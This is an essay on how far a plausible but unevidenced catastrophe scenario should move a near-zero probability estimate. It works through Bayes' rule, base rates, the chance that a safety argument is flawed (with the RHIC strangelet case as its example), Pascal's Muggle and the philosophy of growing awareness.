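# Low-prior catastrophic scenarios: how far a plausible sketch should move an estimate near zero

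## The problem and the terms needed to work on it

People sometimes judge a disaster to be nearly impossible and then hear a concrete account of how it could happen. The account may be short, plausible and hard to fault on the spot, yet contain no new measurement or observation. How far the estimate should then move is partly a question of probability theory. It is also a question for philosophy, because the listener may never have thought of this route to disaster, and for psychology, because a good story can persuade people much more than its probability warrants.

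The problem comes up wherever events are too rare for us to estimate their probability by counting past cases. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, observed that people typically forecast something like a major nuclear accident by building scenarios and weighing them. A defence lawyer does something similar by telling the jury how somebody other than the defendant might have killed the victim. A scenario sketch is a short causal story of this kind, with gaps.

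An invented example, with numbers not based on any measurement, illustrates the problem. A friend asks someone how probable it is that, within 20 years, a technical failure will cause a famine that kills a billion people, with no war or epidemic involved. The person answers off-hand that the probability is one in a million. The friend then offers a sketch of how it could happen. A solar storm (a burst of radiation and charged particles from the sun) disables the navigation satellites, and the networks that rely on their precise time signal fail. Power and payments stay down for months across continents. Food transport stops, and stocks and aid run out before anyone can finish the repairs. The sketch takes less than a minute to tell and leaves a lot out, such as how violent the storm would have to be and why the networks have no backup clock.

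### Two quick replies

The listener might answer that a story is not evidence, so the estimate should not change. Or they might say that they can now picture the scenario happening, so its probability may be 10%.

*An example elevator pitch for AI doom*, a forum post that makes a short case for catastrophe from artificial intelligence, contains traces of both replies. The writer complains of people who dismiss the worry as a claim made without evidence, and concludes that even a 10% chance of AI sterilizing the earth would call for all hands on deck. That conclusion is conditional, but nothing earlier in the pitch favours 10% over one in 10,000. One reader pointed out that the pitch never explained why an AI system that trains its own successors would be dangerous. Another thought one of the steps counted against catastrophe, because a system that works through a chain of prompts has more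 than one chance to refuse a harmful plan.

There is a good case for the reply that a plausible sketch changes nothing. Anyone can invent disasters faster than other people can examine them. The philosopher David Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, calls this the naming game. His example is a "time of carols", a future in which captors tie everyone up and make them listen to Christmas carols without end. Thorstad would not hesitate to put its probability below 10^-100. Part of the reason is that people could make countless strong claims about the long-term future, and most of them exclude one another, so most must have very low probabilities. Naming a scenario is therefore not enough to justify giving it a probability of 1%.

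Thorstad was attacking an argument by another philosopher, Richard Yetter-Chappell, who had written that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation, that is, when one multiplies their size by their probability. Yetter-Chappell replied in the comments that the figure was illustrative. He said he was explaining how expected value works, not trying to persuade someone who thinks the true probability is negligible. That seems a fair defence of the original argument, but it doesn't help a listener who needs to know whether the probability is 1% or one in a million.

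Still, Thorstad asks for better argument, and a sketch can be the beginning of one, so it does not follow that "nothing changes". Suppose the listener said one in a million because they assumed no technical fault could stop food from moving on several continents at once. The sketch describes how a fault might do that, so the listener now has to find something wrong with the sketch or give up that reason.

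The 10% reply also gets this right. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, establish that an outcome is feasible and set bounds on a judged probability. They also warned that scenarios can badly mislead anyone who uses them as the main way to estimate probabilities. A feasible outcome can have a probability of one in a billion or nine in ten. The listener who jumps to 10% has learned that the famine is imaginable and has based the number on how easily they can picture it.

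### Credence, prior and Bayes' rule

A credence is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a person gives to a claim. Their credence before they get new information is their prior, and their credence afterwards is their posterior. The listener's prior for the famine is one in a million.

Connecting the two requires conditional probability. P(A | B) is the probability of A given that B is true, which is the share of cases with B in which A also holds. For example, the probability that a street is wet may be 10% on an average day and 95% given that it is raining.

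The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. For rare events the two figures nearly coincide, as the lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Prediction and Odds* (2022) point out: a probability of one in a million is odds of 1 to 999,999. Bayes' rule then takes this form:

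posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. If H is the claim and E is the observation, the ratio is P(E | H) divided by P(E | not H).

The rule follows from two equations. The probability that H and E are both true equals both P(H | E) × P(E) and P(E | H) × P(H), so those two products are equal. The same holds with "not H" in place of H. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(E), the overall probability of the observation, and leaves the rule. This is convenient because P(E) is usually the hardest of these quantities to evaluate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* notes.

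A single statement can overturn a tiny prior. In *Strong evidence is common*, Xu describes being asked for a name and answering "Mark Xu". The prior odds that a given person has that name are, generously, 1 to 1,000,000, about the same as the listener's odds on the famine. Yet the person who asked would probably have accepted a bet at 20 to 1 that the driver's license said "Mark Xu". Moving from the first odds to the second takes a likelihood ratio of 20,000,000, which the two-word answer supplied. So the size of a one-in-a-million credence is not, by itself, a reason to leave it unchanged.

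The ratio is so large because a person called Mark Xu will nearly always say so, while a person with another name will nearly always give that name instead. Even a liar would have had to pick this name out of an enormous number. The prior was small only because there are so many names, and the stranger had to have one of them. McGrew (2025) makes the general point in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* that a witness loses no credibility by reporting an outcome that is improbable merely because it is specific, like the winning number in a fair lottery. McGrew adds that testimony can substantially confirm its content even when the witness does lose credibility.

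The famine differs from a lottery result because some ticket has to win but no billion-death famine has to happen, and the friend hasn't witnessed anything. *Weak evidence is common*, a half-joking reply to Xu, offers a closer comparison. Its writer recalls being asked "Are you evil?" and saying no. The answer barely changed anyone's mind, since an evil person would also have said no, and the writer puts the likelihood ratio below 2. On this account, strong evidence is common when sources are mostly honest and there are thousands or millions of possible answers, while weak evidence is common when the source may well lie or make a mistake, and seems especially common with yes-or-no questions. Whether the famine will happen is a yes-or-no question, and an inventive friend could tell the solar-storm story even if no famine were coming. To get from one in a million to 10%, the listener would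 need a likelihood ratio of about 110,000.

Fairly strong evidence often leaves a small prior small. The MIT slides use the example of Marfan's syndrome, a genetic disease of connective tissue that affects one person in 15,000. Certain eye problems occur in 70% of people with the disease and 7% of people without it, a likelihood ratio of 10, so a patient with those eye problems has about a one in 1,500 chance of having Marfan's. Suppose the patient can also wrap a hand around the other wrist so that the thumb covers the nail of the little finger. In the slides, 90% of people with the disease can do this, compared with 10% of the population, a ratio of 9. The two ratios can be multiplied only if the signs are independent both among people with the disease and among people without it. If they are, the two signs together raise the odds ninetyfold, but the probability is still only 0.6%.

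Bayes' rule can't raise a prior of exactly zero, because zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* notes that surprising evidence significantly raises the credence in a hypothesis that predicted it, "unless it is zero to begin with". No evidence could therefore persuade someone who literally means that the famine is impossible, though most people who use the word probably mean something like one in a million. The rule also takes the prior as given, so a carelessly chosen prior makes the posterior unreliable. And it applies only to possibilities the person has already considered, which is a problem when the friend's whole contribution is a possibility that is new to the listener.

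### Routes and outcomes

A scenario is a conjunction, a claim that all of several things happen. The probability of a conjunction comes from multiplying:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

Since no probability exceeds 1, the product can't be larger than P(A) or, by the same reasoning, P(B). If a story has three steps, and each has a probability of one half once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a probability of one eighth. Adding a fourth step can only lower that figure or leave it unchanged. The condition in P(B | A) matters because earlier events can make later ones much more likely. Food transport is very unlikely to stop across whole continents in an ordinary year, but much more likely to stop after months without power or payments. Multiplying the ordinary-year probabilities together would make almost any connected chain of events look impossible.

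A disjunction is the claim that at least one of several things happens. If no two of them can happen together, their probabilities add. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of throwing a 10 with a pair of dice, which can come about in three ways: a four and a six, a six and a four, or two fives. Each has probability 1/36, so a 10 has probability 3/36, or one in twelve. Where two routes can both happen, simple addition counts the overlap twice and the sum is too high, so one subtracts the overlap:

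P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Under the extension rule, an outcome is at least as probable as any one way it can happen. For example, throwing a 10 with two dice is at least as probable as throwing two fives, because two fives are one way to throw a 10. Bar-Hillel and Neter (2012) describe the rule that a conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts as a special case, since "A and B" is one way A can happen. People readily break the extension rule when a story supplies a convincing cause, even though the rule sounds obvious.

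A listener can use the extension rule to check whether their estimates are consistent. Someone who hears a sketch and gives it perhaps one chance in a thousand can no longer hold that the outcome has one chance in a million. Someone who insists on one in a million for the outcome must give every route to it one in a million or less, including routes that nobody has yet described. When the two estimates conflict, the rule does not show which one to revise. The listener may have been too confident that the outcome would not happen, or may be too impressed by the route.

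The friend's story is an elevator-pitch scenario, a sketch of a single route to the outcome that is short enough to tell in a minute. It belongs to a cluster of pathways, the set of related routes to the same outcome. In other routes, the satellites might fail for some reason other than a storm, or the power might go down while the time signal is still working. An objection can rule out the pitch while barely lowering the probability of the cluster. If the networks have good backup clocks, the friend's route fails, but a long loss of power from another cause would still stop the lorries. The cluster's probability is also easy to underestimate. Tversky and Kahneman warned that judging by scenarios favours an outcome that one chain of likely steps would produce over an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways. A famine caused by technical failure looks like the second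 kind. The listener's one in a million was an estimate for famine by any technical route, made before the listener had examined any of them.

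## Find out what the near-zero estimate rests on

The listener said one in a million off-hand, and needs to work out where that figure came from before judging how far the friend's sketch should move it. A near-zero estimate may rest on a long record in which the event never happened, a calculation that puts a ceiling on its probability, or a memory of how many earlier predictions of doom failed. Some people lower their estimate in proportion to how enormous the consequences would be, and some just find the scenario strange. One in a million can be a well-supported estimate or hardly an estimate at all, depending on which of these produced it.

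### A long record without the event

The listener might base the estimate on the fact that no technical failure has ever starved a billion people. Five centuries contain 25 periods of 20 years. If the probability of such a famine were 10% in each period, the chance of 25 periods without one would be about 7%, so the record counts fairly strongly against 10%. If the probability were 1%, that chance would be 78%, and if it were one in a million, almost 100%. The likelihood ratio between these last two hypotheses is only about 1.3, so five hundred years of history barely help us choose between them. To exclude anything above one in a million this way, we would need something like 60 million years of records, and satellite navigation is a few decades old.

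Much longer records exist for some dangers, but they are biased because only survivors can examine them. Life on Earth has survived for nearly 4 billion years, but Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005) that this doesn't show planet-destroying events are very rare. Nobody can look back on the destruction of their own planet, so every observer finds a record without one, however common such events are. Earth's survival doesn't even seem to rule out that something sterilizes a typical cosmic neighbourhood every 10,000 years and that ours has been extremely lucky. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) extends this concern to catastrophes in Earth's evolutionary past, since we could only observe a history that led to intelligent observers. This bias matters much less for the famine, since a disaster that killed a billion people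 would leave billions of others to record it.

Most competitive forecasters start from a base rate, the frequency of an event in some class of past cases. In *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt recommends this over starting from stories. Stories convey concrete risks well, but Steinhardt thinks they are a bad way to predict the future because most are far too specific to be probable, and they follow short, simple chains of causes. Real catastrophes tend to have several causes. According to the leading theory of the Black Death, a changing climate drove rodents towards populated regions, and famine had already weakened Europeans.

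Steinhardt collected events that killed at least 1% of the world's population in less than a decade and found 17: eight famines, five wars and four epidemics. Eleven happened after 1500, a rate of about 2% per year. Events that kill ten times the share of people are about a tenth as frequent, so events that kill 10% happen at a rate of about 0.2% per year. The death tolls are partly guesswork, and Steinhardt suspects that the apparent rise in catastrophes over the centuries comes from better reporting.

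A billion people is about an eighth of humanity. At 0.2% per year, the chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity in 20 years is about 4%, which makes one in a million look far too low. But that rate covers every cause, and the listener's question excluded war and epidemics. Only two events on the list killed more than a tenth of humanity, the Black Death and the Plague of Justinian, and both were epidemics. The worst famine killed 1.7%, and technological disasters killed far fewer people. So the base rate gives the listener a reason to go well below 4%, but it doesn't show how far below or set a minimum. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* criticizes the common assumption that a past disaster implies at least a 1% or 5% chance of an unprecedented one orders of magnitude larger.

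One obvious objection to using base rates is that the present is too different from the past. Steinhardt answers that base rates help identify what has changed. New technology in general can't raise the estimate much, because people have developed many technologies and none has caused a catastrophe of this size. A technology deserves more worry if it shares features with the things that have, such as a global scale from the start or the ability to copy itself. Steinhardt thinks AI has several of these features, and adds 10 percentage points for it to a 5% base rate for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity in the next 25 years. I think this answer is right but incomplete, because much of the argument then depends on which features count.

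The choice of reference class can matter more than the counting. Old working notes at the end of Steinhardt's draft put the base rate of extinction from AI at about 2% based on deaths from existing self-organizing systems, 5.4% by 2050 based on extinctions of other species, and 10% based on a mixture of classes.

Failed predictions of doom are also a popular reference class. The same notes mention that people have worried about many new technologies and that none has killed us yet. This is real evidence, but it can lower an estimate only so far. If a hundred comparable warnings have all come to nothing, the chance that the next one is right is probably no more than a few percent. Lowering that to one in a million would take either an enormous number of failed warnings or a specific reason to think this one is less credible than the rest. Where the warnings concern human extinction, the selection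 effect applies again, because nobody would be left to record a correct one.

### Whether an unprecedented event has an agreed probability

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 forum post, calls a probability canonical if it stays about the same across all reasonable scientific frameworks, given the evidence. The chance of a giant asteroid impact is canonical even though no human has seen one, because routine observations of orbits push every reasonable model towards the same narrow estimate. The post argues that the probabilities of truly unprecedented catastrophes, including one caused by advanced AI, are not canonical.

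The argument uses Bayes' rule. Suppose one framework predicts eventual disaster and another predicts safety, but both predict the years before then equally well. Then each quiet year has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and people keep the odds they started with however many quiet years pass. Some events may even widen the disagreement. If an AI system discovers a large number of unknown security flaws, one person may conclude that its abilities are growing faster than our ability to control them and raise their estimate of doom, while another may expect the shock to bring regulation in time and lower theirs.

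The post also points out that people often define an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential, but no finite stretch of history can confirm that a loss is permanent. Any workable test has to stop at some point and will misclassify some futures. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* raises a related objection to reducing particular findings, such as how often current alignment techniques fail, to "15% chance of extinction".

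One reader imagined aliens who see a moon-sized meteor heading straight for their planet, which no meteor has ever hit. The reader argued that the aliens could use physics to estimate their chances, and that the everyday world already contains enough evidence about algorithms, politics and economics for an ideal reasoner to overcome any prior. The author agreed about the meteor, since the aliens would know the mechanism from other observations, but replied that a large amount of data doesn't help unless the rival theories make different predictions about it.

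That reply is correct about two theories that make identical predictions, but real disputes may not be like that. People who disagree about a catastrophe usually also disagree about smaller things that would happen first, and the post recommends finding such precursors and agreeing in advance on what each would mean. It claims only that evidence may leave a wide range of estimates, not that any number is as good as any other. The famine seems closer to the asteroid than to the disputed AI cases, because engineers can measure how networks behave without a time signal, physicists can study solar storms, and a billion deaths would be easy to recognize.

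### A calculated bound and the chance that it is wrong

Measurements like these could lead to a calculation, and calculations often give catastrophes very small probabilities. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argued that if a report puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion, it would be naive for a reader to adopt that figure directly. The figure is the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, and the argument may be flawed.

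Let X mean that the catastrophe occurs and A that the argument is sound. The catastrophe must happen either with a sound argument or with an unsound one, and it can't happen with both, so the two probabilities add:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The multiplication rule for conjunctions turns each term into a product:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

The report supplies only P(X | A), which is one in a billion. Suppose the argument looks very solid, so that the chance of a serious flaw is 1 in 1,000, and suppose that even with a flaw the catastrophe would have only 1 chance in 1,000. Then

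P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The result is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so if the catastrophe did happen, it would be much more likely that the argument was wrong than that a one-in-a-billion event had occurred.

An allowance for error far below 1 in 1,000 is hard to defend for a single long argument. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model in which journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper faced the scrutiny that the top journals get. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. Hospital staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on them. In a random sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors,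 mostly from rounding and copying. None of these figures directly measures error in risk assessments, for which no reliable statistics exist.

The errors can enter at three levels. A calculation can go wrong, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The model can leave something out. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, the designers predicted a yield of 4–8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected the reactions of lithium-7. Or the background theory can be inadequate. Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, at a time when nobody knew about radioactive decay and the heat it produces. For an argument to be sound, all three levels have to hold up:

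P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculation correct)

The last factor needs no condition if arithmetic slips are as likely with a good model as with a bad one.

Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, an error could just as well mean the risk is lower than the report's figure, but an estimate of one in a billion has very little room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. The effect is negligible for moderate risks, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%. Nor do they think the argument is a reason to avoid dropping a pencil, even though nobody can show with complete certainty that dropping one won't destroy the world, because no plausible mechanism connects the two and not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world. They also apply the argument to itself. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take reports at face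 value, the remaining 10% still raises one in a billion to about one in ten million.

The hardest number to supply is P(X | not A). In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, Scott Alexander suggests that when an argument fails, you fall back towards what you would have believed without it. For example, an election model might give the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. If you know nothing else about the race, a bug in the model would put you back near 50%, so the chance of a bug should lower your estimate a lot. More generally, if you are 99% sure of an argument, it shouldn't lower your estimate by more than a factor of 100, because the second term of the formula keeps at least a hundredth of what you would have believed without it.

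In a lottery with a billion players, by contrast, Bob's chance of winning is one in a billion, and the possibility that you have misunderstood the lottery is no reason to raise it. The lottery may be fixed, but you have no more reason to think somebody fixed it for Bob than for any other player. In the formula, P(X | A) and P(X | not A) are both one in a billion, so the weighted average is too. Alexander adds an exception in a footnote. If the organizers might declare everyone a winner and split the jackpot, and if that would count as winning, then most of Bob's probability should come from that possibility.

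So the chance of an error in the argument raises a tiny estimate if the estimate is tiny because of that argument, but not if it is tiny because the outcome is one of many equally likely alternatives. The famine estimate is of the first kind, like the election estimate, because the famine isn't one of a million equally likely outcomes.

### The collider case

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine that smashes gold nuclei together. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), one fear about it seems to have begun when the physicist Frank Wilczek, trying to calm a worry about black holes, raised the possibility of strangelets. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but questions about RHIC's safety spread through the media.

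A strangelet is a hypothetical small lump of strange matter, which would contain strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks found in ordinary nuclei. If strange matter were more stable than ordinary matter, a negatively charged strangelet could attract and absorb one nucleus after another, growing until it had consumed the Earth.

Wilczek, Jaffe, Busza and a fourth physicist reviewed the danger for the laboratory. The revised version of their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, lists four conditions for a disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it, called strangelets, would have to last long enough to matter, their stable form would have to carry negative charge, and the collider would have to be able to make them. The reviewers thought each condition unlikely. The last was especially hard to meet because strangelets are cold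 and the collisions are extremely hot. Physicists have compared it to making an ice cube in a furnace. Using a generous model of production, the reviewers estimated the chance of making one particular kind of dangerous strangelet during RHIC's lifetime at 2 × 10^-35.

They also argued from observation. Cosmic rays have been striking the Moon for about 5 billion years and have caused roughly 10^28 collisions between iron nuclei at energies that older accelerators had reached. The Moon has not turned into strange matter, as it would have if these collisions produced dangerous strangelets that came to rest there.

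This argument is weaker than it looks because two beams that meet head-on in a collider can leave debris moving slowly. When a cosmic ray hits stationary rock on the Moon, the debris continues at nearly the speed of light, and further collisions may destroy a strangelet before it can stop. Dar, De Rujula and Heinz raised this possibility in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999). They calculated that lead and gold collisions on the Moon could show only that the risk was below about one in a thousand over five years. They therefore turned to cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would end up in stars and destroy them in explosions like supernovae, so the observed rate of supernovae limits how many there can be. This gave an upper bound on the risk of 2 × 10^-8 for ten years of running the collider.

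In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) objected to how both groups had interpreted their bounds. Brookhaven's reviewers had derived several bounds from the Moon's survival, using assumptions that varied in caution, and the weakest allowed a risk of about 1 in 10,000 of destroying the Earth. The first version of their report described this as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". With 6 billion people alive, that risk corresponds to 600,000 expected deaths.

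Kent later guessed at how the mistake came about. On the most cautious assumptions, if RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays should have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon. The Moon's chance of surviving would then have been around e^-10,000, so its survival rules out near-certain disaster. But if RHIC had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, the expected number of dangerous strangelets would be one, and the Moon would have had a 37% (e^-1) chance of surviving. Its survival is therefore hardly evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000.

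After Kent's criticism, the reviewers tightened the calculation tenfold and withdrew the comment about margins. Kent believed that the US government had authorized the experiment based partly on the original version, and knew of no attempt to have it reauthorized.

The 1 in 10,000 figure was only an upper bound on the danger, as Kent stressed, and everything in the analyses was consistent with a risk of exactly zero. Jaffe and colleagues never regarded the cosmic-ray evidence as central. They observed that the assumptions that would defeat it, such as strangelets forming only at rest, would not make strangelets more likely to form at RHIC. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, also accepted that the flaws left the theoretical arguments untouched. In the formula, P(X | not A) can stay tiny when one argument fails if another still holds.

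Even so, the history supports allowing for errors in the argument. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the supernova argument. If each step has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of a mistake somewhere is about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the argument was meant to establish. They also noted that RHIC had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the safety case had ignored the selection effect.

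Tegmark and Bostrom tried to repair it. They reasoned that if catastrophes were frequent, most civilizations would find themselves on planets that formed early, whereas the Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. From this they derived a limit of one sterilizing event per billion years and an accelerator risk below 10^-12 per year. Kent's *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* identified a fundamental error in the repair, which is that a strangelet can't destroy a planet that has not formed yet. If planets face a constant danger only after they form, early and late ones have the same chance of lasting long enough for observers to evolve, so the Earth's late formation is not evidence about the size of the danger. The objection has less force for vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would wipe out a region whether or not it contained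 planets. For strangelets, Tegmark and Bostrom could also rely on the survival of other planets and very old stars.

The better way to strengthen such a case is to add independent arguments. Ord and colleagues praise a later study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's more powerful machine, for doing this. In it, Giddings and Mangano argued that any black holes would evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, in which case we would already know from cosmic rays whether they were dangerous. And if they were both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. Someone with several arguments like these can reasonably hold a much lower estimate than someone with one, provided no single mistake would invalidate them all.

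### Zero priors and penalties on enormous claims

If someone skips the calculations, calls the famine impossible and literally means a prior of zero, Bayes' rule will keep their estimate at zero whatever they observe. Ord and colleagues have a better way to read a report that calls a catastrophe impossible. They take it to mean that P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, is zero. P(X) can still be above zero because the argument may be flawed.

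A prior can also be so small that it might as well be zero, because no experience could be strong enough evidence to overcome it. In *Pascal's Muggle*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a shabby stranger who asks for five dollars and promises to save a googolplex of lives in return. A googolplex is a 1 followed by a googol of zeros, and a googol is a 1 followed by a hundred zeros. Suppose the person he asks gives such a big claim a probability of one in a googolplex, so that the expected benefit of paying stays small. The stranger then tears open the sky with blue fire and shows a giant image of himself at a keyboard. The person still refuses to believe him, because the chance that their own neurons have rearranged themselves to fake the whole scene is greater than one in a googolplex.

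The same penalty would distort ordinary science. Yudkowsky imagines a physicist who finds simple equations that fit all the data on dark energy and imply that our descendants could use it to support a googolplex of people. Anyone who applied the penalty would have to reject the equations, however well they fit the data, because they make the present generation too important.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a more principled version, which Yudkowsky calls the leverage penalty. If a handful of people decide the fate of N people, a person chosen at random from the N has roughly a 1 in N chance of being one of those who decide. The penalty therefore applies to the claim that you are in a special position, which is narrower than the claim that something big will happen.

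Evidence can overcome this penalty even when it is severe. Yudkowsky supposes that the future might contain the equivalent of 10^80 centuries of life, all dependent on the roughly 100 billion people who have lived so far. The prior for being one of those people would be around 10^-68. Overcoming it takes 226 bits of evidence, where each bit doubles the odds, and looking around the room provides that much, since almost nobody else in that vast future would see the same things. No one could get enough evidence to overcome a penalty of one in a googolplex. But in Hanson's version, seeing the sky open can make the stranger's claim a billion times more probable. Because the number of lives at stake cancels the penalty, the expected gain from paying him five dollars becomes a billion lives, so a person pays while remaining practically certain that he is lying.

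Yudkowsky finds this suspicious. If the sky did open, he would rather conclude that the prior was wrong. Well-calibrated people should almost never see evidence of ten billion to one in favour of something false, so if they do see it, they should doubt the reasoning that made the claim seem so improbable. He insists that this applies only to evidence you have actually seen. A stranger can't gain credibility by asking you to imagine the sky opening, or by pointing out that you are fallible. If human fallibility raised the probability of every claim, the probabilities of incompatible claims would add up to more than 1.

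One reader objected that bystanders, who have no leverage, could apparently believe the stranger while the person he is talking to could not, even though they all see the same sky. Others argued that probabilities should describe the world and that nobody should adjust them to rescue a calculation of expected value. If enormous stakes cause the trouble, they said, it would be better to limit how much any outcome can count. By contrast, *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken as the most promising way to justify keeping one's wallet, though it concedes that a penalty in the prior won't prevent every reckless gamble. Yudkowsky called the problem wide open, and the bystander objection seems serious to me for anyone who wants the penalty to govern belief as well as action.

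The listener can mostly leave the dispute aside. The friend said that a famine might happen, not that the listener alone could prevent it, so the leverage penalty gives no reason to think the famine improbable. Size does carry a mild penalty in Steinhardt's data, where a catastrophe ten times as deadly is about ten times as rare.

In the same essay, Yudkowsky also warns that a person can become a Muggle when the prior is one in a million, with no absurd numbers involved. They accept the low prior without question, then find a clever reason to discount each piece of evidence against it, such as that deluded people also think they have good evidence. Someone who relies on the record of failed doom predictions is especially prone to this, because they can add every new warning to that record before examining it.

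### When the scenario merely seems strange

Often a near-zero estimate rests only on the event sounding absurd, with no record, calculation or principle behind it. A scenario may sound absurd because it needs many unlikely details, which is a good reason to give it a low prior. On one standard approach, a hypothesis's prior probability halves for every extra bit needed to specify it, so one that needs 20 bits starts at about one in a million. But people are poor judges of how complex a hypothesis is from how it sounds. In Yudkowsky's example, Thor sounds like a simpler explanation of lightning than the equations of electromagnetism, although a complete description of Thor's mind would be far longer.

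A scenario may also seem strange only because of the limits of what the person knows. A source of heat inside the Earth's rocks would have sounded odd to Kelvin's contemporaries, and Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age, which left it out, was more than a hundred times too low. A near-zero estimate that rests only on a scenario's strangeness should be the easiest kind to revise.

The listener's estimate probably also rested on an argument, though an unexamined one. They had assumed that no technical fault could stop food from moving on several continents at once. Suppose they would put the famine at 1 in 1,000 if that assumption were false. Under the formula, they would have to be at least 99.9% sure the assumption is true to keep the overall figure at one in a million. Someone who has never looked into how power grids and payment systems keep time has no basis for being that sure.

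## Decide what the sketch has told you

The solar-storm story could affect the listener's estimate in two ways. It may have raised a possibility the listener had never considered, or it may be evidence about one they had already considered. An engineer who has worried about satellite clocks for years doesn't learn of a new possibility from the friend, but might find it interesting that an outsider arrived at the same worry. Someone who didn't know that power networks need to keep time has to start considering the possibility before they can ask how strong the evidence is.

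Awareness growth means considering a possibility for the first time. In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), the philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson count someone as aware of a possibility only if that person could take it into account in the decision at hand without more evidence or reflection. Unawareness in this sense is broad enough to include both early industrialists, who were unaware that their factories could change the climate, and someone who knows what a surprise party is but doesn't think of one when it matters.

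Awareness can grow without new evidence. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) gives the example of a mathematician who hears of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and learns nothing else. The mathematician may then start to use different methods of proof and change their mind about what is true.

### Why Bayes' rule has no room for a new possibility

Bayes' rule moves credence among possibilities that a person has already listed. Credences in a complete list of exclusive possibilities must add up to 1, so if the listener treats the list as complete, no credence is left for a new possibility. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, points out that the new possibility would then have to start at zero and stay there, so physicists could never have come to believe general relativity, whatever they observed after Einstein introduced it. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*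 (2026) concludes more narrowly that updating can't supply new hypotheses by itself, but that a wider Bayesian framework can accommodate them.

An incomplete list can also cost you money. *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, gives an example in which you think your friend Jan must be a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, and you give each a credence of one third. You would then pay £1 for a bet on each label that pays £3 if that label is correct. If Jan fits one of the three, you break even, but if Jan is a leftist, you lose £3. Together the bets can lose you money but can't make you any, and you would see this only once you had thought of leftists.

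You can become aware of new possibilities in two ways, which Steele and Stefánsson illustrate with a trip to the cinema in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021). You expect a film in French or German, and either a thriller or a comedy. If it occurs to you that the language might be easy or hard to follow, each old possibility splits in two, which is a refinement. If it occurs to you that the film might be a drama, you add a genre missing from your list, which is an expansion.

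The friend's story refines one of the listener's lists and expands another. The listener had already judged "a technical failure causes the famine", and the story splits that into more specific possibilities. It also adds an item to the listener's list of things that can cause a long blackout.

### Credence in "something I have not thought of"

One repair is to reserve some credence for the hypothesis "something I have not thought of". Philosophers call this a catch-all, a term that goes back to Abner Shimony in 1970. A listener considering what might cause a months-long blackout could reserve 10% for causes they can't name. When the friend mentions a lost time signal, the listener can move four of those percentage points to it, leave six for causes still unnamed, and keep the old figures for everything else. This turns the expansion into a refinement of the catch-all, and the listener can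 apply Bayes' rule from there.

The usual objection is that nobody has a principled way to choose the 10%. We normally judge a hypothesis by how well it fits the evidence, and "something else" makes no particular predictions. The philosopher Wesley Salmon wrote of the "utter intractability" of its probability. Steele and Stefánsson also doubt that the idea is coherent, because defining "everything else" would seem to require a complete set of possibilities from which to subtract the listed ones, and nobody making such a list has that set. They accept that people can entertain such vague propositions but see no proof that rationality requires it. Romanovskiy similarly concludes that a person may include a catch-all if they assign it no definite prior or likelihood, but that the arguments that everyone should always include one fail.

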